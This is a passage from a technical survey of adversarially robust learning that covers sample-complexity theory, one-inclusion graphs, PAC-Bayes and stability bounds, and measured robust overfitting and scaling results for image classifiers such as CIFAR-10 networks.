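The test set here serves as a real ghost sample. The unseen original of each altered test input lies within r of it, so the predictor gives both the same label and errs on the altered input exactly when it errs on the original. Because the learner checks the test inputs directly, the proof can count labellings of the 2n originals with the ordinary Sauer–Shelah lemma, although that lemma is not enough in the usual setting. The bound therefore contains neither d* nor D. The learner is proper.

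In ordinary learning, a method of this kind is easy to adapt to new inputs. The learner holds back half its training inputs, mixes the new input in with them, and treats the mixture as a test set. The new input is then no more likely to be mislabelled than any other. This argument fails with an adversary because the held-back inputs are unaltered and the adversary can concentrate on the new one, which may be mislabelled even when the average error over the batch is low.

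### Averages over the perturbation set

The fraction of U(x) on which the predictor errs is a much milder loss than the adversarial one. Its expectation is the ordinary risk on randomly perturbed inputs, so ERM on perturbed training examples learns every VC class at the ordinary rate. But keeping this loss low gives little protection from an adversary who can search for errors. A predictor that errs on 1% of every perturbation set has an average-case risk of 1% and an adversarial risk of 100%.

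Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-Case Robustness*, looked for losses between the average and worst case under which proper learning is still possible. One family consists of losses that change with slope at most L as a function of the share of U(x) on which the predictor errs. The contraction inequality bounds the Rademacher complexity of such a loss by L times that of the average-case loss, which gives a sample size of order L²d/ε². For example, a loss that rises linearly from 0 and reaches 1 when the predictor errs on 1% of U(x) has L = 100, which makes the sample size bound 10,000 times larger than for the average-case loss.

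A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when the share passes 1% has no finite slope, and Raman and colleagues proved that proper learning can then fail again. A small change to the private-point example shows the difficulty. If all predictors share a block of errors covering exactly 1% of each U(x_i), and each private point becomes a tiny interval, a predictor exceeds 1% at exactly the inputs where it has a private interval. The class still has VC dimension 1, but its predictors produce every loss pattern.

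In *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues let the adversary choose a probability distribution from a given family instead of a point, and the loss is the predictor's error rate under that distribution. Randomised smoothing is an example, because the adversary picks an input and the defence then adds noise. If each input has k possible distributions, about d/ε² points sampled from each distribution can be used to estimate all predictors' error rates under it at once. The counting argument for finite perturbation sets then gives a sample size of order d log(dk/ε)/ε².

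Attias and Hanneke (2023) extended the compression approach to real-valued predictors in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*. They replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts how many inputs the predictors in a class can place above and below chosen levels by a fixed margin. They proved that finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin is enough for robust learning, and that convex classes also have proper learners.

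### Ordinary learners and unknown perturbations

A developer may have a good ordinary learner but no way to run RERM. The 2015 algorithm of Feige and colleagues needs only ordinary ERM, but calls it 4n ln(k)/ε² times. Ashtiani and colleagues report that a 2020 reduction by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro works with any ordinary learner and needs only on the order of log² k calls, and that the three also proved that on the order of log k calls can be necessary. The tolerant learner that moves the training points, trains on them and smooths the result makes a single call, but it must evaluate its predictor at many random points to label each input.

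All these methods assume that the learner can examine U(x). Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if the learner can only draw random points from U(x), even a tolerant learner may need a number of draws exponential in D. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied learners that discover the perturbations by interacting with an attacker. Their bounds on the number of attacks involve the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversarial sequence of examples can force on the best online learner. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, a learner given only a list of candidate perturbation maps can also succeed under extra assumptions, such as nested maps and access to a perfect attack.

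Adversarial training and the 2019 learner use U only at the training inputs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, call such learners local and prove that local learners can fail on easy problems. Their example has 3n pairs of inputs. Every predictor labels the first input of each pair 1 and the second 0, and may give either label to a third point between them. For each pair, a coin toss determines which of the two inputs the adversary can move to the middle point. P is uniform over the 6n inputs.

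A local learner with n examples has seen at most n of the pairs. For each of the other pairs, it has to guess the label of the middle point. The guess is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong guess makes the learner fail on one of the pair's two inputs. The learner's expected adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. A learner that knows U everywhere needs no examples, because U determines the right label for every middle point.

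### The global one-inclusion graph

To use U everywhere, Montasser and colleagues adapted a graph that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994 for ordinary learning. The vertices of the ordinary one-inclusion graph are the labellings that a class can produce on n given inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one input. The learner gives each edge a direction. If it knows all the labels but one and both values are possible, it predicts the value in the labelling that the edge points to. The number of leave-one-out mistakes for a labelling is therefore the number of edges that point away from it. Haussler and colleagues proved that the edges can be directed so that at most d point away from any vertex, so the leave-one-out error is at most d/n.

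An adversary breaks this method because the learner sees an altered input z instead of x. Each z in U(x) can lead to a different graph and a different prediction, and the loss is 1 if any of these predictions is wrong.

The global one-inclusion graph covers all possible inputs at once. Each vertex is a data set of n labelled examples on which some predictor in the class has zero adversarial loss. An edge joins two data sets if they share n − 1 examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. The edge is labelled z.

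Suppose, for example, that the only inputs are 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and that the adversary can change an input by at most 1. The class contains four predictors, which all output 1 at 1 and 11 and 0 at 3 and 13, and differ only at 2 and 12. No predictor can be robustly correct at 2, because the adversary can move it to 1 or 3, where the outputs differ. The same is true of 12. The usable examples are therefore (1, 1), (3, 0), (11, 1) and (13, 0).

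With n = 2, no vertex contains both (1, 1) and (3, 0), because they require different labels at 2. Likewise, none contains both (11, 1) and (13, 0). Four vertices contain one example from each group and form a square. The other four repeat a single example and have no edges. Directing the edges around the square gives the following rule.

| Training example | Altered test input z | Edge, with its direction | Prediction at z |
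|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1) | 2 | {1, 11} → {3, 11} | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 12 | {3, 11} → {3, 13} | 0 |
| (13, 0) | 2 | {3, 13} → {1, 13} | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 12 | {1, 13} → {1, 11} | 1 |

For the data set {(1, 1), (11, 1)}, a learner trained on (11, 1) fails on (1, 1), because the adversary presents 2 and the rule predicts 0. A learner trained on (1, 1) succeeds on (11, 1). Every vertex of the square has one outgoing edge, so the leave-one-out error is at most 1/2. No other choice of directions gives a lower maximum number of outgoing edges per vertex, because the square has four edges and four vertices, so the average is always one.

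In larger graphs, several edges may leave a vertex because of the same example, through different perturbations or different neighbours. Together they cause only one adversarial mistake, so Montasser and colleagues define a vertex's adversarial out-degree as the number of examples with at least one outgoing edge. If an example (x, y) has no outgoing edge, the learner trained on the others predicts y at every z in U(x). The leave-one-out error is therefore at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n. Because the examples are exchangeable, this also bounds the expected population adversarial risk after n − 1 examples.

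The optimal learner directs the graph's edges to make the largest out-degree as small as possible. In the realisable case, its worst-case expected risk after 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner after n examples.

The proof uses an arbitrary learner A to choose the edge directions. For each vertex of 2n examples, it trains A on n random draws from those examples and finds the probability that A fails under attack on each example missing from the draws. If this probability is below 1/2, all edges for that example point towards the vertex. This rule never gives an edge two opposite directions, because A gets the same training data at both ends and cannot give z two labels. An example can have an outgoing edge only if A fails on it at least half the time, so a low risk for A implies a low out-degree.

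### The dimension and the conjectures

Montasser and colleagues use the same graph to determine which problems are learnable. For each combination of class and perturbation map, they define a dimension g. It is the largest n for which the graph on data sets of size n has a finite subgraph where, however the edges are directed, some vertex has adversarial out-degree at least n/3.

In the example with four predictors, g = 3. When n = 3, the graph still has edges, such as the one between {1, 1, 11} and {1, 1, 13}. Each edge must point away from one of its ends, giving an out-degree of 1. For larger n, no out-degree exceeds 1, which is less than n/3.

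A class is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when g is finite. The realisable sample complexity lies, up to constants, between

g/ε and (g/ε) log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

For data sets larger than g, some choice of directions gives a learner with an expected risk of at most 1/3, and boosting then lowers the risk to ε. The reduction from the agnostic to the realisable case gives an agnostic bound of order g/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. These results close the infinite gap that the robust shattering dimension left. For example, when the class contains all functions and the adversary is all-powerful, d is infinite but g is at most 1.

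The learner is not a practical algorithm, since its graph can have infinitely many vertices and edges. Nor did the 2022 results remove the exponential dependence on d. The best general bounds on g were d·d* and the VC dimension of the adversarial loss class, both up to logarithms. Montasser and colleagues stated three conjectures about g and possible replacements for it:

- A simpler dimension also determines the sample complexity. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an edge for every example at every vertex. The square above has this property for n = 2. Without an adversary, this dimension equals d.
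- The robust shattering dimension d_U can stay bounded while g grows without limit, so d_U does not determine which problems are learnable.
- For every class and every perturbation map, g is at most a constant times d. This would remove the exponential factor, and it follows from the sample-size bounds proved in 2026.

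## Bounds that depend on the trained model or the training algorithm (2021–2026)

The norm bounds hold for every network whose weight norms are within given limits, including networks that training would never produce. A bound can be smaller if it uses more information about the trained predictor or how the algorithm found it. PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far the distribution over predictors learned from the data is from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data.

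### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The theorem concerns a random predictor. Before seeing the sample, the learner fixes a probability distribution Q₀ over predictors, called the prior. After training, it may choose any other distribution Q, called the posterior, and it classifies with a predictor drawn from Q. The cost of moving from Q₀ to Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(Q‖Q₀) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h)/Q₀(h) )

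It is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors that were unlikely under Q₀.

For a fixed h and any β > 0, Hoeffding's lemma shows that exp(β(R(h) − R̂(h))) has an expectation of at most exp(β²/(8n)). The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds for the average over Q₀. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most exp(β²/(8n))/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. A general inequality, E_Q[X] ≤ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln E_Q₀[exp(X)], converts this into a statement about Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

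average of R(h) over Q ≤ average of R̂(h) over Q + ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ) )/β + β/(8n)

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, prove this version for adversarial loss. The adversary doesn't change the proof, because the adversarial loss of a fixed h still depends on only one example.

If the prior is uniform over M predictors and the posterior picks a single one, the KL divergence is ln M, the same term as in a union bound. The bound is tighter when the posterior Q is closer to the prior. For n = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and a well-chosen β, the bound on the gap is 1.7 percentage points if the KL divergence is 0, and 10 points if it is 100.

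The theorem also covers majority votes weighted by Q. A vote errs at a point only if predictors with at least half the total weight err there, so its adversarial risk is at most twice the Q-weighted average of the individual predictors' adversarial risks.

### Averaging over perturbations

Applying the theorem directly requires the worst perturbation of every training example for every voter. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, use random perturbations instead. They give each example a distribution over its permitted perturbations and define two milder risks. The averaged risk is the probability that the vote errs on one random perturbation of a fresh example. The averaged-max risk is the probability that it errs on at least one of k random perturbations. They prove that

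averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ population adversarial risk

For the earlier example predictor, which errs on 1% of every perturbation set, the averaged-max risk with k = 100 is 63%, while the adversarial risk is 100%. An upper bound on the averaged or averaged-max risk is therefore not an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Viallard and colleagues also bound the difference between the averaged and adversarial risks by the total variation distance between randomly perturbed and worst-case inputs. But this distance can be as large as 1, and computing it requires finding the worst-case perturbations, which the method was meant to avoid.

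For the averaged risk of a vote, their bound is twice

average training loss of the voters + √( ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / (2n) )

It doesn't improve with k, because further perturbations of the same example are not new independent examples.

They tested it on six two-class tasks, three from MNIST and three from Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The voters were decision trees. They used about 7,000 examples to train the trees and the prior weights, and another 5,000 to adjust the weights and compute the bound. They made the random perturbations by attacking the vote with its prior weights and then adding small uniform noise. The table shows results for MNIST with ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. Iterated FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step.

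| Digits | Training | Attack | Measured adversarial risk | Measured averaged risk | Bound on averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | adversarial | projected gradient descent | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 5 or 6 | adversarial | projected gradient descent | 5.7% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| 4 or 9 | adversarial | projected gradient descent | 14.8% | 11.1% | 36.0% |
| 4 or 9 | ordinary | iterated FGSM | 44.7% | 15.7% | 38.7% |
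| 4 or 9 | ordinary | projected gradient descent | 63.2% | 52.0% | 105.9% |

The first four bounds are below 1, which none of the weight-norm bounds for deep networks achieved. Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds also hold for the ordinary adversarial risk. This is true when training and testing use the same attack, but in the fourth row the measured adversarial risk is 6 points above the bound. The theorem bounds only the averaged risk, so this result does not contradict it. The true adversarial risk could be higher still, because the attack used to measure it may miss some adversarial examples.

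Splitting the data also helps. Viallard and colleagues fit the trees to only the first 7,000 examples and use the other 5,000 to choose which version of the trees to keep. They save the trees and prior weights after each of 20 passes through the training data, then keep the version with the lowest loss on attacked copies of those 5,000 examples. A union bound over the 20 versions keeps the theorem valid and adds only ln 20, or about 3, to the KL divergence.

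The bound on the averaged-max risk is looser, at 14.3% for the first row. It adds a penalty when different perturbations fool different voters. With trees that output a number between −1 and 1 instead of a definite label, this penalty raised the bound to 139%, although the measured risk hardly changed.

### Adding noise to a network's weights

A posterior that consists of one network has infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior. Neyshabur and colleagues solved this problem for ordinary loss by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. If the noise usually changes each score by less than γ/4, where γ is the required margin, a bound for the noisy network implies a bound for the trained one.

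With noise of standard deviation σ and a prior centred at zero with the same spread, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². More noise makes the divergence smaller, so the proof uses as much as the margins allow. Under attack, the noise must leave the worst-case margin nearly unchanged, even though changing the weights may change which input is worst. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) compares the noisy and original networks at the same altered input, as in the covering argument for deep networks. If the noise barely changes the scores at every input the attacker can reach, it also barely changes the worst-case margin.

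For an ℓ2 attack of radius r on a ReLU network with L layers of width m and inputs of length at most B, the gap is at most of order

√( (B + r)² L² m ln(Lm) · (s₁s₂…s_L)² · Σ (F_j/s_j)² / (γ²n) )

plus a small term for an unlucky sample. Here s_j is the spectral norm of layer j and F_j its Frobenius norm. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, compare this with a 2019 bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse that covered only particular attacks and had an additional factor. With ten layers of spectral norm 2, r = 0.1 and a loss whose gradient has length at least 1, that factor is about 210,000. The 2023 bound removes it, and the only change from the ordinary bound is that B becomes B + r.

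However, the bound still contains the product of spectral norms and is again above 1 for realistic networks. The margin γ can't usefully exceed √2·B·s₁s₂…s_L, so the expression is at least L√( m ln(Lm) Σ(F_j/s_j)² / (2n) ). Ignoring constants, this is about 75 for 50,000 examples and ten 512 × 512 layers whose weights have equal magnitude and random signs. It would be 6.6 even if F_j/s_j were 1, its smallest possible value, in every layer.

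Jin and colleagues let the noise in different weights be correlated. Their bound adds −ln det C_j to the KL part for each layer j, where C_j is the correlation matrix of that layer's noise, and replaces the factor L²m with one that depends on the correlations between rows and columns of weights. They conclude that reducing the correlations tightens the bound. Since det C_j is at most 1, with equality when the noise is uncorrelated, the added term is smallest in that case, and so is the new factor. At best, therefore, their bound has the same form as the 2023 one, up to logarithms.

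The trained weights are fixed numbers and have no correlations, so Jin and colleagues estimate C_j from the curvature of the loss around those weights. They then simplify the estimate into a penalty on correlations between the units of each layer. They report that adding this penalty to adversarial training improves robustness. The reported improvement does not depend on the bound being below 1.

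In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to remove the dependence on width. A message-passing network classifies a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Their adversary can move every node's features by up to r and rewire the edges arbitrarily. The network outputs only K scores, one per class, so a small change in a block of weights affects the output along at most K directions. The posterior can use little noise in those directions and the same amount as the prior in the others, so that the noise level in the others adds nothing to the KL divergence. This replaces m ln(Lm) with K. For L = 10, m = 512 and K = 10, the bound falls by a factor of about 21.

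One step of the argument is weak because the lemma behind it equates the change in output with its linear approximation, which is exact only for very small noise. The K directions also depend on the input graph, but the theorem requires one noise distribution that works for all graphs. Liang and colleagues report no experiments, so there are no bound values to compare with measured risk.

### The noise of training itself

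Xu and Zhang take the posterior from the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, so repeated runs end at different weights. Xu and Zhang model the distribution of the weights at each time as Gaussian, and the adversarial loss on the training data as quadratic around those weights. They aim to explain robust overfitting, in which adversarial risk rises on test data late in training while it keeps falling on training data.

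Consider one direction in weight space, where the loss has curvature λ and the batch gradients have variance v. With learning rate α and the momentum setting they use, 0.9, the variance of the weights in this direction settles at a value τ² that satisfies

λτ² = 10αv / (2 − αλ/1.9)

This spread adds λτ²/2 to the average training loss. The formula requires αλ < 3.8, so training is stable only when the curvature λ is below 3.8/α, which is 38 at α = 0.1 and 380 at α = 0.01.

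They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), with r = 8/255. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. The first drop immediately reduced λτ² by a factor of about ten, and the test risk fell too. But the lower rate also let training enter regions of higher curvature. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient variance doubled, so λτ² rose again, along with the test risk. In a network trained without an adversary, curvature and gradient variance fell almost to zero after the second drop. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also perturbs the weights during training, kept both lower but left a high training loss.

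This is a correlation between curves, and Xu and Zhang do not compute the full bound numerically. They estimate at most the 20 directions of highest curvature and leave out several terms. In the PAC-Bayes inequality, λτ² is part of the average training loss over Q, while the KL term limits the gap between that average and the population loss. The part of the KL divergence that they track stayed roughly constant between the drops in learning rate. A rise in λτ² therefore raises the bound on population loss but does not explain why population loss should rise above the average training loss of the same noisy weights.

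### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds do not need a prior or a model of the noise. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant b if replacing one training example changes its expected loss on any example by at most b. The loss here is a continuous substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the hinge loss, again evaluated at the worst perturbation.

To see how this limits the gap, suppose we retrain with a fresh example Z′ in place of the training example Z_i. The retrained model's loss on Z′ has the same expectation as the original model's loss on Z_i, because each model is evaluated on an example it was trained on and all the examples come from P. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the original and retrained models' losses on Z′, which is at most b.

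We compare two runs of SGD that make the same random choices on samples of n examples that differ in only one. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and the step size α is small enough, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. The distance between them can grow only at a step on the example that differs, which is about one step in n. If no gradient is longer than G, each such step adds at most 2αG to the distance, so after T steps the expected difference in loss is at most 2αG²T/n.

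With an adversary, the loss is no longer smooth. In the earlier example of a classifier with score wx, where x = 1 has label +1 and r = 0.5, the worst input jumps from 1.5 to 0.5 when w changes from negative to positive. The hinge loss under attack, which is 1 − w + 0.5|w| near w = 0, therefore has a kink at w = 0. Suppose one run is at w = 0.01 and the other is at w = −0.01. With α = 0.1, a step on this example moves them to 0.06 and 0.14, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

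*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) treats the adversarial loss as a general non-smooth function. For a convex loss, a step on a shared example can increase the squared distance between the runs by up to 4α²G². Over T steps, this adds a term of order αG²√T to the stability bound. Unlike the ordinary term, this one does not shrink as n grows. It also remains when r = 0, even if the original loss is smooth and the adversarial loss therefore has no kinks.

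*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) relates the extra term to the radius r. If the gradient changes by at most c per unit of movement in the input, the adversary can change the difference between the two runs' gradients by at most 2cr. Each step then adds at most 2αcr to the distance, and the extra term is of order αcrGT. This term is zero when r = 0 but grows in proportion to the number of steps.

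With G = c = 1, α = 0.001, T = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the ordinary term is about 0.0002, ignoring constants. The 2021 analysis adds 0.1, and the 2022 analysis adds 0.3 for r = 0.03. In both analyses, stopping early gives a smaller bound, and in practice it also reduces robust overfitting. These calculations assume a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. Xu and Zhang say that such worst-case guarantees are often loose and depend on assumptions that training in practice doesn't meet.

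Later work mostly changed the algorithm or the assumptions. Xing and colleagues had already proposed adding noise during training so that the weights rarely land on a kink in the loss. In 2024, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues obtained a uniformly stable training method by replacing the adversarial loss with its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of it. Tian and Mao (2025) dropped the smoothness assumptions and measured how far the attack's perturbation moves when the weights change. They attribute robust overfitting partly to the sign function in projected gradient descent, which can turn a tiny change in a gradient into a full-sized change in the perturbation.

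### An interval from the training set alone

For some convex training problems, the training sample gives both a lower and an upper bound on population adversarial risk. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies support vector regression, which predicts a band of values for a number y. The predictor errs if y falls outside the band, and has adversarial loss 1 if the adversary can move the example outside it.

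Training minimises the half-width of the band, plus a penalty on its slope and a penalty for each example that falls outside. To make the band robust, the user can replace each example with a finite set of altered versions. The theorem still covers the full, usually infinite, set of perturbations. It depends on the adversarial complexity s, the number of training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

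- The adversary can move the example outside the band.
- One of the versions used in training lies exactly on the edge of the band.

Deleting the other n − s examples would leave the solution unchanged, so the predictor is a function of only s examples and has zero adversarial loss on the rest, as in a compression scheme. For every distribution in which y has a density given x, the population adversarial risk lies in an interval determined by s, n and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

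In one example, Campi and colleagues generated 500 points along a curve and let the adversary move each one anywhere within a small disc around it. The band trained on the unaltered points contained all 500. Seven points determined its position, but 24 discs crossed its edge, including the discs around those seven. So s = 24, and the training adversarial risk is 24/500, or 4.8%. For δ = 0.0001, the theorem bounds the population adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%.

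A union bound over all sets of determining examples would give an upper limit of about 20%. The theorem gives a tighter limit because each sample has exactly one such set, so the events whose probabilities a union bound adds cannot occur together. When Campi and colleagues instead trained on five points from each disc, s fell to 7, the interval became 0 to 5.5%, and the band was 13% wider.

They also used data from 16 flights in which NASA studied loss of control in a small remotely piloted aircraft. They predicted the lift coefficient, a measure of the lift on the aircraft, from 1,350 measurements taken on 12 flights.

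| Training | s | Interval for adversarial risk | Errors on four other flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the original measurements | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% | 1.92% |
| On 15 altered versions of each | 14 | 0.20% to 2.93% | 0.34% |

The last column does not measure adversarial risk, because each new measurement shows only one possible change. To estimate that risk, Campi and colleagues multiply the column by four, as if each set of four measurements were the options available to one adversary. This gives 7.6% and 1.36%, which both fall inside the intervals, though Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough.

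The method needs no test set, and the user can check several radii without retraining. But it requires a convex training problem, which excludes neural networks. Finding s also requires checking exactly whether each perturbation set crosses the edge.

Classification is also an obstacle because it can violate the theorem's assumption that, for any fixed predictor, an example has zero probability of lying exactly on the edge. In a support vector machine, the corresponding method for classification, an example is on the edge when its label times its score is exactly 1, so a predictor with the constant score 1 puts every input labelled +1 there. Campi and colleagues expect to extend their results to classification, including the non-convex problem of minimising the number of training errors, but have not yet proved this.

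## The gap measured in trained networks (2018–2026)

The standard early example of a large adversarial generalisation gap is a CIFAR-10 network, cited by Yin and colleagues in 2018, with 96% accuracy under attack on the training set and 47% on the test set. Later experiments showed that this 49-point gap depends heavily on when training stops and how many different images the network sees, and that a remedy can shrink the gap partly by increasing the training risk.

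Unless another radius is given, the adversary in these experiments can change each pixel by up to r = 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments measure all risks with attacks, not certificates.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the standard CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the training and test adversarial risk. They reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The test adversarial risk fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the training adversarial risk kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving with more training, so developers are used to training for as long as they can.

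The same thing happened on every data set they tried.

| Data set | r | Lowest test adversarial risk during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs in 100 classes | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet experiments continued training networks that another group had already trained. The final risk on ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 9 points across epochs. Under ℓ2 attacks, the rise in risk ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

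Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between training methods. The published test adversarial risk of TRADES, 43.4%, was widely regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training, but came from a network saved early in training. Rice and colleagues found that the risk rose to 50.6% when TRADES ran to the end. Using the same architecture and attack, they reached 42.3% with plain adversarial training by stopping it early, slightly better than the published TRADES result.

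Choosing the best epoch by its test risk biases the result, so the experiment was repeated on a smaller network with 1,000 training images held out for validation. The epoch with the lowest validation risk had a test adversarial risk of 46.9%, while the lowest test adversarial risk at any epoch was 46.7%. A sample of 1,000 is enough because the rise in adversarial risk is large compared with the Hoeffding margin, which is 6.7 points even for 200 saved networks at once.

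### Remedies that did not replace early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, tuning each one. These included cutout, which hides a patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images.

| Remedy | Lowest test adversarial risk | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% |
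| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with guessed labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The first entry in the last column is for the network selected using the validation set. None of the other methods did better by the end of training. A weak penalty did not prevent the rise, and one strong enough to prevent it also stopped the network from fitting the training data well. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves with the same rise and a worse best epoch.

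Only the extra images, from the 2019 experiments of Carmon and colleagues, clearly improved on early stopping, and only in combination with it. The final risk with these images, 47.1%, is an average over epochs whose risks fluctuated by several points, so it reflects instability more than a steady rise.

### Generated images

Collecting half a million relevant photographs is often impossible. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead used images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. To keep the amount of training fixed, they still used 50,000 images per epoch, with 35,000 drawn from the pool of generated images and 15,000 from the original training set. The table shows the results for a 28-layer network trained for 400 epochs and tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite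 of four attacks.

| Generated images in the pool | Best epoch | Test adversarial risk at that epoch | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 1 million | 394 | 36.7% | 36.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 35.5% | 35.5% |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting had disappeared. As the pool of generated images grew, training accuracy under attack fell and test accuracy rose. Some of the reduction in the gap is thus a worse fit to the training data, but the test column shows that much of it is a real improvement.

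Wang, Pang and colleagues reported a final gap of nearly 60 points without generated images. The gap could be at most 53.5 points, because in their own table the network still classified 46.5% of test images correctly under the attack used for that comparison.

They attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. Training length also matters. Training for 400 epochs draws only 14 million generated images, which leaves most of a pool of 50 million unused. With a pool of 20 million and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs reduced the final risk from 36.2% to 32.7%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs raised the risk slightly.

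Higher-quality generated images also lowered the risk, from 42.2% with a million images from a generator stopped after 5 steps to 36.7% with a million images generated in 20 steps. When the training data included generated images, Cutout and four other ways of altering the training images gave no improvement over ordinary cropping and flipping.

These results fit the theory that robust learning needs more data, but they don't test the sample sizes it predicts. In a PAC bound, n is the number of independent draws from P. The generated images all derive from the same 50,000 photographs and the assumptions built into the generator, so a million of them can't be counted as a million draws.

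Measurements of certified accuracy suggest that the generated images do more than make networks harder for standard attacks to break, at least for networks designed so that their output cannot change quickly with the input. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that generated images raise the certified accuracy of such networks by up to 8 points. It also cites measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

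### Larger networks

Rice and colleagues found that wider networks mostly had lower test adversarial risk, both at the best epoch and at the end of training, whereas by classical reasoning a larger network should overfit more. But at every width, the risk rose substantially between those two points. Wang, Pang and colleagues also found a lower risk for a larger network. With a million generated images and the same training schedule, it was 34.5% for a 70-layer network and 36.7% for a 28-layer one.

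With a fixed computing budget, though, a larger network leaves less for data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. For a network with N weights and n images of perfect quality, they fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

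loss = A/N^α + B/n^β + E

The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fit implied that earlier record-holding networks had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights, by about a point.

In these runs, with rare exceptions, the network saw each generated image only once. Its loss on an image just before training on it is therefore an unbiased estimate of its loss on the generator's distribution, as with a test set. The best of these networks, trained on 300 million different generated images along with the CIFAR-10 images, still had a test adversarial risk of 26.3%. Because this kind of training leaves little room for memorisation, most of that remaining risk is probably not a generalisation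 gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. They suspected that some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the network, and from the results the team judged 727 of them invalid. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

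Their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark doesn't follow from the standard definition of adversarial loss, which requires only that the classifier give the original label throughout U(x). A classifier can do this even where people see something else, unless the perturbation sets of two differently labelled images overlap. The human study does show that the benchmark may require labels nobody would want.

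### Benchmark results in late 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 of its entries. These were the highest accuracies under attack:

| Data set | Norm and radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
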